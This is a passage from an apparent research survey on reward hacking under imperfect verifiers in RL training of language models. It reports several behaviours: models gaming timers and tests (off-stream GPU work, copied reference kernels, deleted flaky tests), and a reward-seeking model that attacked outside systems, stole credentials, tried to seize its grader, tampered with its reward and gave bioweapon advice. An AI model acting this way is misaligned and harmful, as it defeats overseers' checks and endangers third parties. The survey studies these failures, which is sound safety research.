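Whether process counts as an attribute depends on why the designers care about it. If they want sound reasoning only because it leads to answers that are also correct elsewhere, a bad process is a sign of missing inputs. If they value process for itself, perhaps because people need to read and check the reasoning, it is an unmentioned attribute. Gupta and Joshi similarly note that in maths, a right answer reached through invalid steps is an accepted error if the designers meant to reward valid reasoning, but a correct response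 if they meant to reward answers.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports a small experiment that comes close to the theorem's pattern. DeepSeek's engineers had noticed their models mixing languages in their reasoning, which the accuracy reward did nothing to discourage. In a test, a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning became steadily less consistent in language during training. They then added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. Consistency stayed stable, maths performance was about the same, and coding performance dropped slightly.

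Language consistency, which the proxy ignored, got worse during training against verifiable rewards. Protecting it slightly lowered the score on one of two benchmarks, which suggests some competition between language consistency and performance, at least in coding. But the experiment gives no evidence that language consistency would have fallen to its worst possible value.

Copying an answer takes fewer steps than deriving it, so an agent with a limited budget can raise its chance of passing by taking a shortcut, such as downloading a fix, instead of following the process the designers wanted.

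### Bugs in the verifier

Besides leaving things unchecked, a verifier can wrongly score what it does check. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, searched for such defects by *fuzzing*, a software-testing method that feeds a program many awkward inputs to find those it mishandles. Ray wrote deliberately faulty verifiers for maths answers, JSON tool calls (structured requests to use another program) and small coding tasks, along with a stricter version of each. The faults were ordinary programming mistakes. The maths verifier accepted a response if the first number in it was right, and the code verifier counted printing the expected text as solving the task.

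| Verifier | Wrong responses accepted by the faulty version | Accepted by the strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Maths answers | 83.2% | 0% |
| JSON tool calls | 86.9% | 0% |
| Small programs | 55.7% | 0% |

Ray planted the bugs and chose the responses to trigger them, so these results don't estimate how often working verifiers fail, but they show how many errors one careless line can let through. In the maths verifier, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the accepted errors from 100 of 120 to 28, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the rest. In the code verifier, ignoring printed output cut them from 55 of 100 to 26, and hidden tests removed the rest.

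Ray also tried three open-source checkers. Math-Verify, a library for checking maths answers, accepted 10 of 60 responses that Ray had labelled wrong. All ten contained the correct value but not in the required form, so whether accepting them was an error depends on how strict the task is about format. A JSON checker accepted none of 80 bad tool calls, but only because it could not parse any of them. This does not show that it would catch a well-formed call with the wrong contents.

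The incomplete-proxy theorem does not cover bugs like these, so not every accepted error supports it. The theorem assumes that the proxy correctly measures the attributes it includes and ignores the rest, whereas a buggy maths verifier measures correctness itself wrongly. Skalse and colleagues' result does apply, because it allows any mismatch between the proxy and true rewards.

### Random and systematic errors

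Ray notes that each bug lets through a recognisable family of wrong responses, so these bugs are quite unlike random errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier's error as *random* if, given whether the response is correct, the chance of a wrong verdict does not depend on the prompt or on anything else about the response. The error is *systematic* if that chance does depend on them, for instance if the verifier accepts any response that contains a certain word.

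The mathematics of random error is simple. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, let ρ₀ be the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong response and ρ₁ the chance that it rejects a correct one. If a policy is correct with probability g, its average reward is

ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) × g.

Suppose a grader makes random errors, accepting wrong responses with probability ρ₀ = 0.2 and rejecting correct ones with probability ρ₁ = 0.1, whatever they say. A wrong response then has an expected reward of 0.2 and a correct one 0.9, so raising the share of correct responses, g, from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the average reward from 0.55 to 0.62. A policy may be rewarded for a single wrong answer by chance, but no kind of wrong answer earns more than another on average. As long as ρ₀ + ρ₁ is below 1, the policy can raise its average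 reward only by being right more often. Random errors shrink the gap in expected reward between correct and wrong responses, here to 70% of what it would be without errors, and their main effect is to slow training.

Suppose the verifier's only fault is to accept anything containing the word "Certainly", one of the triggers Egashira and colleagues used. Say that 40% of responses are correct and 1% of the wrong ones contain the word. The verifier then accepts 1% of wrong responses, and the average reward is 0.406. If the policy learns to begin every response with "Certainly", the verifier accepts all wrong responses and the average reward rises to 1, although still only 40% of responses are correct. If the verifier's errors were random, it would still accept only 1% of wrong responses. An error rate measured before training is therefore weak evidence of how often a systematic error will occur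 once training is under way. Controlled experiments covered in a later section support this.

A policy can benefit from only some systematic errors. Gupta and Joshi call an accepted error *exploitable* only if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce that behaviour. They describe a maths checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. The fault is consistent, but a policy can hardly take advantage of it without more or less solving the problem. A wrong entry in an answer key is similar, because learning it doesn't help a policy earn reward on other questions.

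Unless a test is flaky, a test suite gives the same program the same result every time, so nearly all its errors are systematic. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real verifiers' errors can depend on content and treat their two error rates as averages. Systematic errors strengthen the case for applying theorems about optimisation against an imperfect proxy to RLVR, since a strong optimiser could not exploit random noise. How much they strengthen it depends on how many of them are exploitable, which audits of fixed responses cannot measure.

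### Learned reward models and rubrics

Reward models and language models that act as verifiers can respond to readability, tone and caution, which test suites don't measure, but they also make systematic errors, especially on text unlike their training data.

According to Gupta and Joshi, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a set of maths problems and accepted no wrong ones. A language model judging the same problems rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Llama-3-70B accepted a lone punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase in place of an answer 80.6% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 did so 6.0% of the time. Some models mostly make the opposite error, such as a maths reward model that rejected 39.2% of correct responses but accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones.

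DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of its reasoning training partly because it had seen reward hacking, and partly because retraining the models would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the pipeline. *DeepSeek-R1* documents a case of hacking in which training raised the score from the helpfulness reward model while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. That reward model read only the final summary of each response, so even a learned grader can leave the process unchecked by design.

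This experience is evidence against the claim that the theorems fit RLVR better, because DeepSeek considered the strength of the optimiser when choosing its proxy and kept its long runs for rules that it considered hard to exploit. If other developers do the same, the longest runs will tend to use the proxies with the fewest exploitable errors, and the extra optimisation will do less harm than one might expect from the theorems.

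The argument has two limits. First, DeepSeek was worried about proxies that misjudge unusual text, but the incomplete-proxy theorem is about attributes that a proxy leaves out, and a test suite leaves out more than those proxies do. Second, DeepSeek's confidence in rules came mainly from maths and programming contests, where a correct final answer is most of what people want. DeepSeek had done little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because the evaluations took too long to run. In software engineering, Rajan found wrong patches that pass the tests, and maintainers want much more from a patch than that it passes.

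Rubric graders fall between tests and reward models. A rubric is a list of written criteria, and a language model judges whether a response meets each one. Rubrics can cover attributes that are hard to test, since adding "the code is readable" to a rubric is far easier than writing a test for it. But the model's mistakes become errors in the grade. Gupta and Joshi report that one weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria on medical rubrics and 19.8% on scientific ones.

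A better judge still grades only on the criteria that the rubric's writer included. In the medical training runs that Gupta and Joshi describe, a weak judge gave more and more undeserved credit as training went on, but a strong judge did not. Yet on 78.4% of prompts, other judges who compared responses without the rubric preferred the model from before training.

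## A pass/fail reward has a ceiling, but the loss may not

In the incomplete-proxy theorem, the damage arises because the robot can always give up a little more of something the designer values to gain a little more proxy reward. A pass/fail verifier stops this trade once a program passes every test, because the program cannot earn any more reward. This cap on reward does not limit the loss, since a program can earn the full reward and still do harm that the tests don't measure.

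### The two-attribute example with a cap

In the earlier example, true utility was s₁ + s₂, the constraint was exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) ≤ 2, and the proxy was s₁. Suppose the reward is instead 1 if s₁ is at least 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The programmer, who has two hours, must spend about an hour and a half on the tests to reach 0.4.

| s₁ | s₂ | Reward | True utility | Hours on tests | Hours on readability |
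|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | −0.68 | 1 | −0.28 | 1.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | −5 | 1 | −4.6 | 1.49 | 0.007 |
| 0.4 | −100 | 1 | −99.6 | 1.49 | almost 0 |

The state (0.4, −0.68) is the best for the designer among those that earn the reward. Its true utility is −0.28, a little below the best possible value of 0 and well above the robot's starting value of −1. But every lower value of s₂ earns the same reward, down to whatever lower bound s₂ has.

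Both of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems require a proxy that is continuous and strictly increasing, and this reward is neither. Using the smaller of s₁ and 0.4 as the reward would make it continuous, but still not strictly increasing. Above 0.4 the proxy stops rising, so a robot can optimise it completely and stay at (0.4, −0.68) for good. It can also stay at (0.4, −100), so the loss in the theorem is still possible but no longer guaranteed.

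The flat stretch at the top helps the designer because a further sacrifice there gains nothing. A maximum alone would not have this effect. The original proxy also had a maximum, at about 0.693, and the robot did its worst damage on the way there.

The position of the cap also matters. If the reward required only s₁ ≥ 0, the best possible state would earn it, so the designer would not have to give up any true utility. If it required s₁ ≥ 0.6, the best rewarded state would have a true utility of −1.13, so earning the reward would always leave the designer worse off than at the start. A demanding test suite and a tight budget can therefore still force a loss, but a limited one.

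### How training chooses among equal rewards

When many states earn the same reward, the outcome depends on the learning process. Suppose the reference model writes two kinds of passing program. Tidy programs are at (0.4, −0.7), with a true utility of −0.3, and messy programs are at (0.4, −5), with a true utility of −4.6.

| Share of passing programs that are tidy, before training | Average utility with a vanishing KL penalty | Utility if training keeps only the commoner kind |
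|---|---|---|
| 75% | −1.4 | −0.3 |
| 25% | −3.5 | −4.6 |

A vanishing KL penalty preserves the original proportions of correct responses, as in the earlier examples. Without a penalty, the more common kind tends to take over. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which training samples the more likely of two correct responses more often, and so reinforces it more often, which makes it even more likely. In one run the paper reports, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went through a set of maths problems 20 times. Accuracy on new problems levelled off early, while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. The later updates mainly narrowed the range of correct responses. Selection among equally rewarded responses can therefore continue long after the model has stopped improving on new problems.

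If the reference model's tendencies are good, this selection is fairly benign, but a small penalty for effort can change that. Some recipes, for example, penalise long responses to save computing power. If developers similarly subtract 0.01 from the reward for every hour spent, a messy program, which takes half an hour less than a tidy one, scores about 0.005 more. The proxy then falls as readability rises, so its maximum is at the lowest possible readability.

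GRPO can magnify such a difference, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight passing programs, four tidy and four messy, each messy program gets an advantage of +1 and each tidy one −1, almost however small the charge. With a pure pass/fail reward, all eight advantages would have been zero. (In variants of the algorithm that leave out the division, the effect stays proportional to the charge.)

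### Saturation and the supply of harder tasks

A prompt is *saturated* when the policy passes it in every rollout, so GRPO gets no training signal from it. Saturation is common for strong models. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) sampled eight responses from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to each of about 78,000 maths problems from widely used RLVR collections. The model solved about 81.5% of the problems in all eight attempts and 6.3% in none. Only the remaining 12.2% had mixed results and therefore gave a training signal.

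A model that answers a prompt correctly 92% of the time will pass eight out of eight attempts about half the time, so eight passes do not prove mastery. But a prompt the model passes eight times out of eight contributes little to training, and the benchmark results reflect this. Training on the whole collection raised the model's average over eight maths benchmarks by 1.1 points, while training on the best filtered subset raised it by 5.8.

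Saturation would therefore slow optimisation if developers kept the same prompts, but in practice they replace them. Lu and colleagues start from problems that are hard for the model. Stronger models break each one into simpler subproblems, write harder variants of the simplest ones, and combine these into new problems that need the same kinds of reasoning. The team keeps a new problem only if between one and seven of eight rollouts solve it and at least one correct solution fits within the length limit. These problems raised the benchmark average by 8.6 points. *LiteResearcher* (2026), which presents a framework for training research agents, uses the same one-to-seven rule to select questions before each stage of training.

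Training can continue for a very long time if there are enough suitable tasks. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run with over 100 million rollouts in four weeks, about 19 times as many as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. The model's abilities kept improving as the company added computing power, with no sign of a plateau.

Suppose the programmer in the capped example improves and can do in two hours what used to take three. The constraint becomes exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) ≤ 3, and the best possible state now has s₁ slightly above 0.4, so passing no longer requires any sacrifice. If the designer responds by raising the threshold, the sacrifice returns. A filter that keeps only the tasks a model sometimes fails effectively raises the threshold whenever the model improves. This suggests that the conflict between passing and everything else continues after the model saturates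 old tasks, as long as new tasks keep arriving at the edge of its ability.

Harder tasks also change which responses pass. *Kevin* (2025) reports on training models to write GPU kernels, small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program it was meant to replace, or wrapped it in new code. According to the paper, the model could barely write a correct kernel of its own, so hacked kernels were probably the only ones that earned a positive reward, and normalisation within the group then reinforced them disproportionately. Using a stronger 32-billion-parameter model helped, but that model still avoided the hard part of some tasks.

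The one-to-seven rule doesn't screen out such cases if it relies on the verifier's pass/fail results, because a problem that the model cannot solve but can cheat on in two of eight attempts looks the same as a problem of suitable difficulty.

### Rewards without a practical ceiling

Some verifiers measure a quantity instead of checking for a pass. A game agent can receive more reward for every point it scores, and an agent that speeds up code can receive more for every microsecond it saves. Such rewards appear to be strictly increasing.

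In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write faster kernels for the 250 tasks in the KernelBench benchmark. The reward was the running time of a reference program divided by that of the new program, so halving the new program's running time doubled the reward.

KernelBench's timer covered only the main stream, one of several queues in which a GPU can process work. The model learned to write programs that moved their work to other streams, which the timer didn't measure. In the first implementation, 82 of the 250 programs (32.8%) did this, producing an apparent overall speedup of 18 times, although the calculations were no faster. Other programs shrank the task or returned stored results from earlier. GitHub users found one that delayed its calculation until the correctness check, after the timer had stopped.

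Li and colleagues changed the clock so that it waited for every stream to finish. The final model's programs were 3.12 times as fast as the reference on average, with a median of 1.42 and a maximum of 120. Some of the large gains were real. One program ran 64 times as fast because it replaced a full matrix multiplication with an operation that gives the same result with much less computation. A very high score is therefore a reason to check for cheating, but not proof of it.

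A chip can only do so much work per second, so a kernel's real speed has a ceiling, and *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) measures kernels against that limit. But if a program can interfere with the clock, its measured speed can grow without limit as the recorded time approaches zero. The error in this reward is therefore unbounded even though real speed is bounded, which is close to the heavy-tailed case in which a KL penalty may offer little protection.

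But a faulty clock, like a buggy maths verifier, falls outside the incomplete-proxy theorem. Numerical precision fits the theorem better. A kernel can run faster by calculating with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones and converting the result at the end. *SOL-ExecBench* detected this exploit more than any other, in 259 kernels, or 6.4% of all submissions. (Agents produced these submissions when asked to solve the tasks, so the figure does not measure an effect of training.) Precision competes with speed for the same hardware, and the verifier checks only that the result stays within a set tolerance. A robot that optimised only for speed would lower precision as far as the tolerance allowed. The verifier therefore sets a lower bound on precision, the neglected attribute, and a sensible tolerance keeps the loss small.

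Training on speed may not come close to complete optimisation either. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a reward that added a correctness score to the speedup, which was capped at three times. In one run, the share of kernels at least as fast as the reference rose steadily, but the share at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps. The policy had learned to replace trivial parts of a program and leave the slow parts alone, which Liu and colleagues call lazy optimisation. Any extra speedup below the cap increased the reward, but the policy stayed far from the maximum.

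The limit of three is part of a pattern in which developers put the ceiling back. Li and colleagues clipped their reward at 1.5 standard deviations from its average, to stop the policy from concentrating on any one high-scoring program. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, went further and used only four reward levels:

- −1 for an incorrect kernel
- 1 for a correct one
- 2 for one more than 5% faster than the standard version
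- 3 for one that was also more than 5% faster than the output of torch.compile, an automatic optimiser

The model trained with these levels beat torch.compile on 96.8% of tasks, compared with only 60.4% when the reward was the raw speedup. Dai and colleagues attribute the gap to outliers in the raw speedup and its bias towards kernels that are easy to speed up. If they are right, a capped reward can produce faster code than a reward for speed, which gives developers a practical reason to avoid the kind of proxy that the theorem assumes.

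Research problems are an exception because the aim is to find the single best solution. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) trains a model on one problem at a time, with a continuous reward and a method that favours the most promising solutions. This is about as close as RLVR comes to the theorem's robot. The potential harm depends on what the score omits. In mathematics the score omits little, because researchers want a better bound, but a kernel scored on speed may be less precise or harder to maintain.

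### What sets the size of the loss

The second limit is on how far the neglected attributes can fall. Developers usually run training rollouts in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that they can discard afterwards. Inside a sealed sandbox, an agent can write a wrong program, waste computing time or delete files that nobody needs. The tests ignore much of what happens there, but little of it can get very bad.

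That protection depends on the environment staying sealed. In 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The company found three by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed some transcripts, and a later scan of those found the fourth. The incidents happened in evaluations rather than training rollouts, but a training environment with the same kind of leak would carry the same risk. A score for completing the exercise would not reflect the harm to the other organisations, however large it was.

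Agents that maintain live systems can cause losses without any leak, because their tools are meant to change things that people rely on. Marklund and colleagues' result on catastrophe applies to agents of this kind. It needs four conditions:

1. The objective scores outcomes instead of actions, and the designers fix it before the agent learns about its environment.
2. The agent knows the environment and carries out the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.
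3. Optimising an arbitrary reward in this environment would turn out much worse than following a policy chosen without any knowledge of it.
4. The proxy carries less information about the true reward than the theorem requires for safety.

This result still holds when the reward is capped. The theorem allows ties, and when several outcomes share the highest proxy reward, the agent chooses among them by a fixed order unrelated to the designer's wishes. If most attainable outcomes that pass the tests are bad, it will probably choose a bad one. A trained language model instead favours responses that the reference model already tended to write. This difference favours RLVR, but it shrinks as training moves the policy away from the reference model.

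The second condition involves the agent's capability. An agent that acts at random on a power company's software would struggle even to get a change accepted, so it could do little harm. Marklund and colleagues stress that the danger in their model comes from competence. Even a capable agent, however, has on average at most a chance p of bringing about any given outcome, so a proxy that picks out one safe outcome is of little use if circumstances make that outcome unattainable. The designer needs roughly 1/p safe outcomes for at least one to be attainable, or a million if p is one in a million, which is why 1/p appears in their information bound. The theorem does not cover an agent with less complete knowledge of its environment.

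The third condition fails in a sealed sandbox. The world outside stays much the same whatever reward the agent pursues there, so optimising the wrong reward is hardly worse than doing nothing. The theorem can therefore fail to apply to a coding agent during training, yet the same agent can come much closer to meeting its conditions once a company connects it to live systems. Successful RLVR also moves the agent towards the second condition, because it makes the agent better at bringing about the outcomes it aims for.

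### Habits carried from training into use

A deployed model with frozen parameters could still pursue something like its old reward if training taught it a general habit of seeking high scores. On its alignment blog, OpenAI calls a model *reward-seeking* if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. During training, such a model can look just like one that tries to solve the task, but it gets more reward wherever the grader is faulty.

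In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested what happens when a model gets many chances to learn this habit. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus with large-scale reinforcement learning on 80 environments from the company's production training that they knew were hackable. They regard the experiment as a plausible picture of a real training run without Anthropic's usual work to prevent and detect reward hacking.

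The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, learned to hack its rewards in training and then behaved badly in other settings. The team built simulations based on real security incidents. In one, the team told Hacker-Opus that it had real internet access but that only targets inside the exercise were in scope. Hacker-Opus attacked another organisation's infrastructure even after describing it as real. In a second, it stole credentials, moved through a computing cluster, tried to fetch the answer key and attempted to take over the grader. A third included notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, but had stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus confirmed that the site appeared to be real and then attacked it to get the answers.

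Elsewhere, the model was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it tried to satisfy a grader by giving advice on making biological weapons. Its written reasoning expressed a strong desire to please the grader or score well. The version before this training never carried out an unauthorised cyberattack.

A hack in a training environment might do no more harm than a wrong answer, but the habit behind it can lead to much more harmful actions, and so a larger loss, where the model has more powerful tools. Hacker-Opus resembles the theorem's robot only in situations that offer a score to pursue. Where there was no clear grader, or where misbehaving could not earn a high reward, it appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task.

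The attacks took place in simulations, and the training set contained far more known loopholes than a carefully prepared one would, so the results do not estimate how often ordinary models behave this way. The starting version had also had less reinforcement learning overall than Hacker-Opus, so comparing the two does not separate the effect of hacking from that of long training on scored tasks. Separating them would require a third model, trained for as long as Hacker-Opus but on repaired environments. Qi and colleagues therefore conclude only tentatively that reward hacking is a plausible risk factor in recent security incidents.

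The reassuring findings also call for caution. Ordinary behavioural evaluations gave little sign that Hacker-Opus was misaligned, so they could have missed other problems too. An earlier Anthropic experiment on reward hacking did find sabotage. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model deliberately wrote a weakened tool when researchers asked it to help detect misalignment. Training on human preferences then made the model behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned when programming.

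## Theory of training against a fixed, faulty verifier

A model can develop a habit of cheating only if training reinforces it, so it matters whether incorrect responses that the verifier accepts become more or less common relative to correct ones during a run. The verifier rewards both equally. Several papers from 2026 work out what happens when the verifier stays the same throughout.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

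Take a single prompt, and suppose an optimiser with a KL penalty can set the probability of every response separately. Adding a sliver of probability to a response y raises the average reward in proportion to r(y), the reward for y. It raises the penalty in proportion to β × [ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1], where π is the policy and π₀ the reference model. At the best policy, moving probability from one response to another cannot help, so the gain minus the cost must be the same for all of them. Rearranging gives the rule described earlier,

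π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one.

With a reward of 0 or 1, this multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, exp(1/β)/Z, so the hacked share stays at its starting value.

Suppose 36% of the reference model's responses are correct, 4% are wrong but accepted, and 60% are rejected, and β is 0.1. Then exp(1/β) is about 22,026, and Z is 0.6 + 0.4 × 22,026, or about 8,811. Accepted responses become 2.5 times as likely, so the best policy gives correct responses 90% of the time and wrong but accepted ones 10% of the time. Almost nothing is rejected, but the share of accepted responses that are wrong is still one in ten, as in the reference model.

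If the verifier accepts every correct response, the formula also implies that this optimum never lowers correctness on a prompt. Z is a weighted average of 1 and exp(1/β), so it cannot exceed exp(1/β), and the multiplier for correct responses is therefore at least 1.

A verifier that consistently rejects some correct responses can break this guarantee. In the limit of small β, correctness falls only when the verifier accepts a smaller fraction of correct responses than of wrong ones. For example, if it accepted only 2 of the 36 percentage points of correct responses, along with the 4 points of errors, correctness would end at 33%.

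The guarantee about the hacked share holds for each prompt, but not for the average over prompts. Suppose a model answers an easy prompt correctly 90% of the time and never writes an accepted error on it. On a hard prompt, it is correct 1% of the time and writes accepted errors 9% of the time. Across the two prompts, 9% of accepted responses are wrong. After training with a very small β, the easy prompt goes to 100% correct and the hard one to 10% correct and 90% accepted errors. Correctness has risen on both prompts, but the overall hacked share is now 45%. Hard prompts have the most rejected responses to replace, so their mixture of correct responses and errors makes up a larger share of accepted responses after training.

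The size of β matters little once it is small. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a formula for the β that produces a chosen pass rate. In this formula, 1/β is the log of the target odds of passing minus the log of the starting odds. Raising the pass rate from 40% to 90% takes a β of 0.38, which is far larger than DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.001.

### Graded scores

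The same formula gives a much worse result when the reward can take values between 0 and 1. Suppose a grader gives 0.8 to the correct responses in the example, 1 to the errors and 0 to everything else.

| β | Correct, pass/fail reward | Correct, graded reward | Errors, graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 53% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 89% | 75% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 55% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 14% | 86% |

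With the graded reward, correctness first rises as the penalty weakens and then collapses, because the highest-scoring responses, which are errors, gain the most probability. In the pass/fail column, correctness levels off at 90%. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in experiments. When a model was trained on a graded check that overlooked padding, the check's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. A pass/fail check soon gave every response full marks and so provided no further training signal.

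Unreliable tests can turn a pass/fail reward into a graded one. Suppose a flaky test suite fails correct programs 5% of the time at random, while an agent that deletes the flaky test passes every time. The expected rewards are then 0.95 for a correct program and 1 for the exploit. At β = 0.01, training multiplies the odds of the exploit relative to a correct program by exp(0.05/0.01), or about 148. A policy that started with 36% correct programs and 4% exploits would end up writing correct programs only 6% of the time.

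### Why real training can miss this optimum

Many recipes leave out the KL penalty (setting β to zero). Dymetman points out that infinitely many policies then earn the maximum average reward, because any mixture of accepted responses will do. These include a policy that is always correct and one that always writes the error that the verifier accepts. The path of training determines which policy results.

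Moya and colleagues give a minimal example of such a path. The policy has one adjustable score for each response, and a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Plain gradient ascent raises the score of an accepted response at a rate proportional to its current probability, so the gap in probability between common and rare accepted responses widens. The table applies their equations to three starting points, each with a single rejected response at 60% probability.

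| Starting probabilities | Hacked share at the start | Hacked share once 99% of responses pass | Correctness at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct response at 36%, one error at 4% | 10% | 1% | 98% |
| Twelve correct responses at 3% each, one error at 4% | 10% | 11% | 88% |
| One correct response at 4%, one error at 36% | 90% | 99% | 1% |

With a vanishing KL penalty, the hacked share would have stayed at 10%, 10% and 90%. Training without a penalty does better in the first row, where it nearly eliminates the error. It does much worse in the last row, where correctness drops from 4% to 1%, although the penalised optimum would have raised it to 10%.

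The middle row is perhaps the most relevant to coding, where a task may have many valid solutions and one convenient exploit. At the start, nine in ten accepted responses are correct, but the error gains because it is the most common single response. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) proves for a similar model of GRPO that the most common correct approach eventually replaces all the others. An error that always passes would be rewarded just like a correct approach, so it could replace the others in the same way. But this could take extremely long because learning slows as the prompt saturates. In the middle row, the error has gained only about one point by the time 99% of responses pass.

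These examples still give every response its own score. In a neural network, responses share parameters, and the network may be unable to represent the best policy. Dymetman gives an example with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. The verifier accepts a sequence if its first and last symbols match, but the policy chooses each symbol based only on the one before it. It therefore cannot copy the first symbol into the last place unless the middle one matches too.

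As β shrinks, this policy does not keep the accepted sequences in their original proportions, even with a KL penalty. At β = 0.2 it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1 it puts 97% on 000 alone. Training rewards a higher pass rate, and this policy can pass most easily by repeating one symbol. Dymetman proposes this as a likely mechanism in larger models but does not present it as a theorem. With a faulty verifier, the same mechanism could lead a policy to adopt an exploit because the exploit is easy to represent. One trick that works on every prompt may be easier to learn than a different correct solution for each.

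Chance also plays a part, because each update uses only a few rollouts. If 4% of responses are accepted errors, 72% of groups of eight contain none, but the next group might contain two. Rad and colleagues compare these fluctuations to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. Their size is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rollouts. Without a penalty, nothing in the reward reverses random changes in the hacked share.

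### When correctness falls as reward rises

Moya and colleagues derive a general condition for reward hacking that applies even when parameters are shared. They model training as *gradient flow*, in which the parameters move continuously in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response.

Let p be the probability of acceptance and q the hacked share, so that correctness is p(1 − q). Then

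rate of change of correctness = (1 − q) × (rate of change of p) − p × (rate of change of q).

The first term is the correctness gained as more responses pass, and the second is the correctness lost as errors make up more of the accepted responses. In the example with p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, a rise of one percentage point in acceptance adds 0.9 points of correctness if the hacked share stays constant. The hacked share would have to rise by 2.25 points to cancel that gain.

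Proposition 3.1 states that training produces a later policy with higher reward and lower correctness than an earlier one if and only if the second term exceeds the first at some moment. One moment is enough because gradient flow raises the reward whenever the parameters move, and they must be moving if correctness is falling. Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable reward requires only that such a pair of policies exist, whereas Proposition 3.1 gives the condition under which training produces one.

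Proposition 3.2 explains what makes the hacked share grow. Let g be the direction in parameter space that raises the log probability of correct responses fastest, with length equal to the rate of increase. Let h and n be the same for accepted errors and rejected responses. While all three kinds of response have some probability, the hacked share grows exactly when

(h − g)·(g − n) + q × |h − g|² > 0.

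The second term, the *hack bias*, is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so training pushes a policy more strongly towards these errors if it already makes many of them.

The first term is *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive when changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour errors over correct responses. For example, a coding agent might learn to read the test file before it writes any code. This helps it write correct programs instead of failing ones, but it may help even more in writing programs that just return the expected outputs. When leakage is negative, learning to be correct also favours correct responses over errors, and this effect can outweigh the bias.

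Moya and colleagues check the condition in a simulation with eight prompts and 48 possible responses to each, where they can calculate every gradient exactly. Two thirds of responses pass at the start.

| Hacked share at the start | Hack bias | Leakage | Sum | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.6 | Rises |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | −1 | 0.2 | Rises, then falls |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | −1 | 1.0 | Falls throughout |
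| 0.3 | 1.2 | +1 | 2.2 | Rises briefly, then falls |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | −3 | −1.8 | Rises |

The three runs with a starting share of 0.3 differ only in the features of their rejected responses, so the acceptance rate and the hacked share together are not enough to predict whether a run will go wrong. The condition also applies only to the current policy. The three directions change as the policy changes, so a positive sum may later become negative.

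### A language model trained on a partial check

Moya and colleagues used Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, to test whether the pattern holds in ordinary training. Each prompt gives a rule for replacing the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits, then six digits to convert. The right answer has 12 digits, but the verifier checks only the last two. Every prompt also contains a hint with a mistake in its first ten digits and the correct last two, so a model that copies the hint passes the verifier with a wrong answer.

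The team taught the model this directly instead of waiting for the model to discover it. They first fine-tuned it on a mixture of 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected answers, then ran GRPO without a KL penalty for 20 rounds, with 16 rollouts per round.

| Result on test prompts | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Hacked share | 56.2% | 97.8% |

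All five runs changed in the same directions, and so did the runs from a second mixture with fewer rejected answers. The exact optimum with a KL penalty could not have been below 30.5%, and would have been about 44% if every prompt had the same mix of responses. The fall to 2.2% therefore results from how the model learns and was not necessary to maximise this reward.

The seeded start limits how far the experiment's results apply to other runs. Copied hints were already more common than correct answers when GRPO began, at 39.1% against 30.5%, and copying is one simple trick that works on every prompt. In the models above, both features favour the error. A better test of ordinary RLVR would begin with a hacked share of a few per cent, closer to what Rajan found in public collections of coding trajectories.

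### What the verifier's feedback cannot reveal

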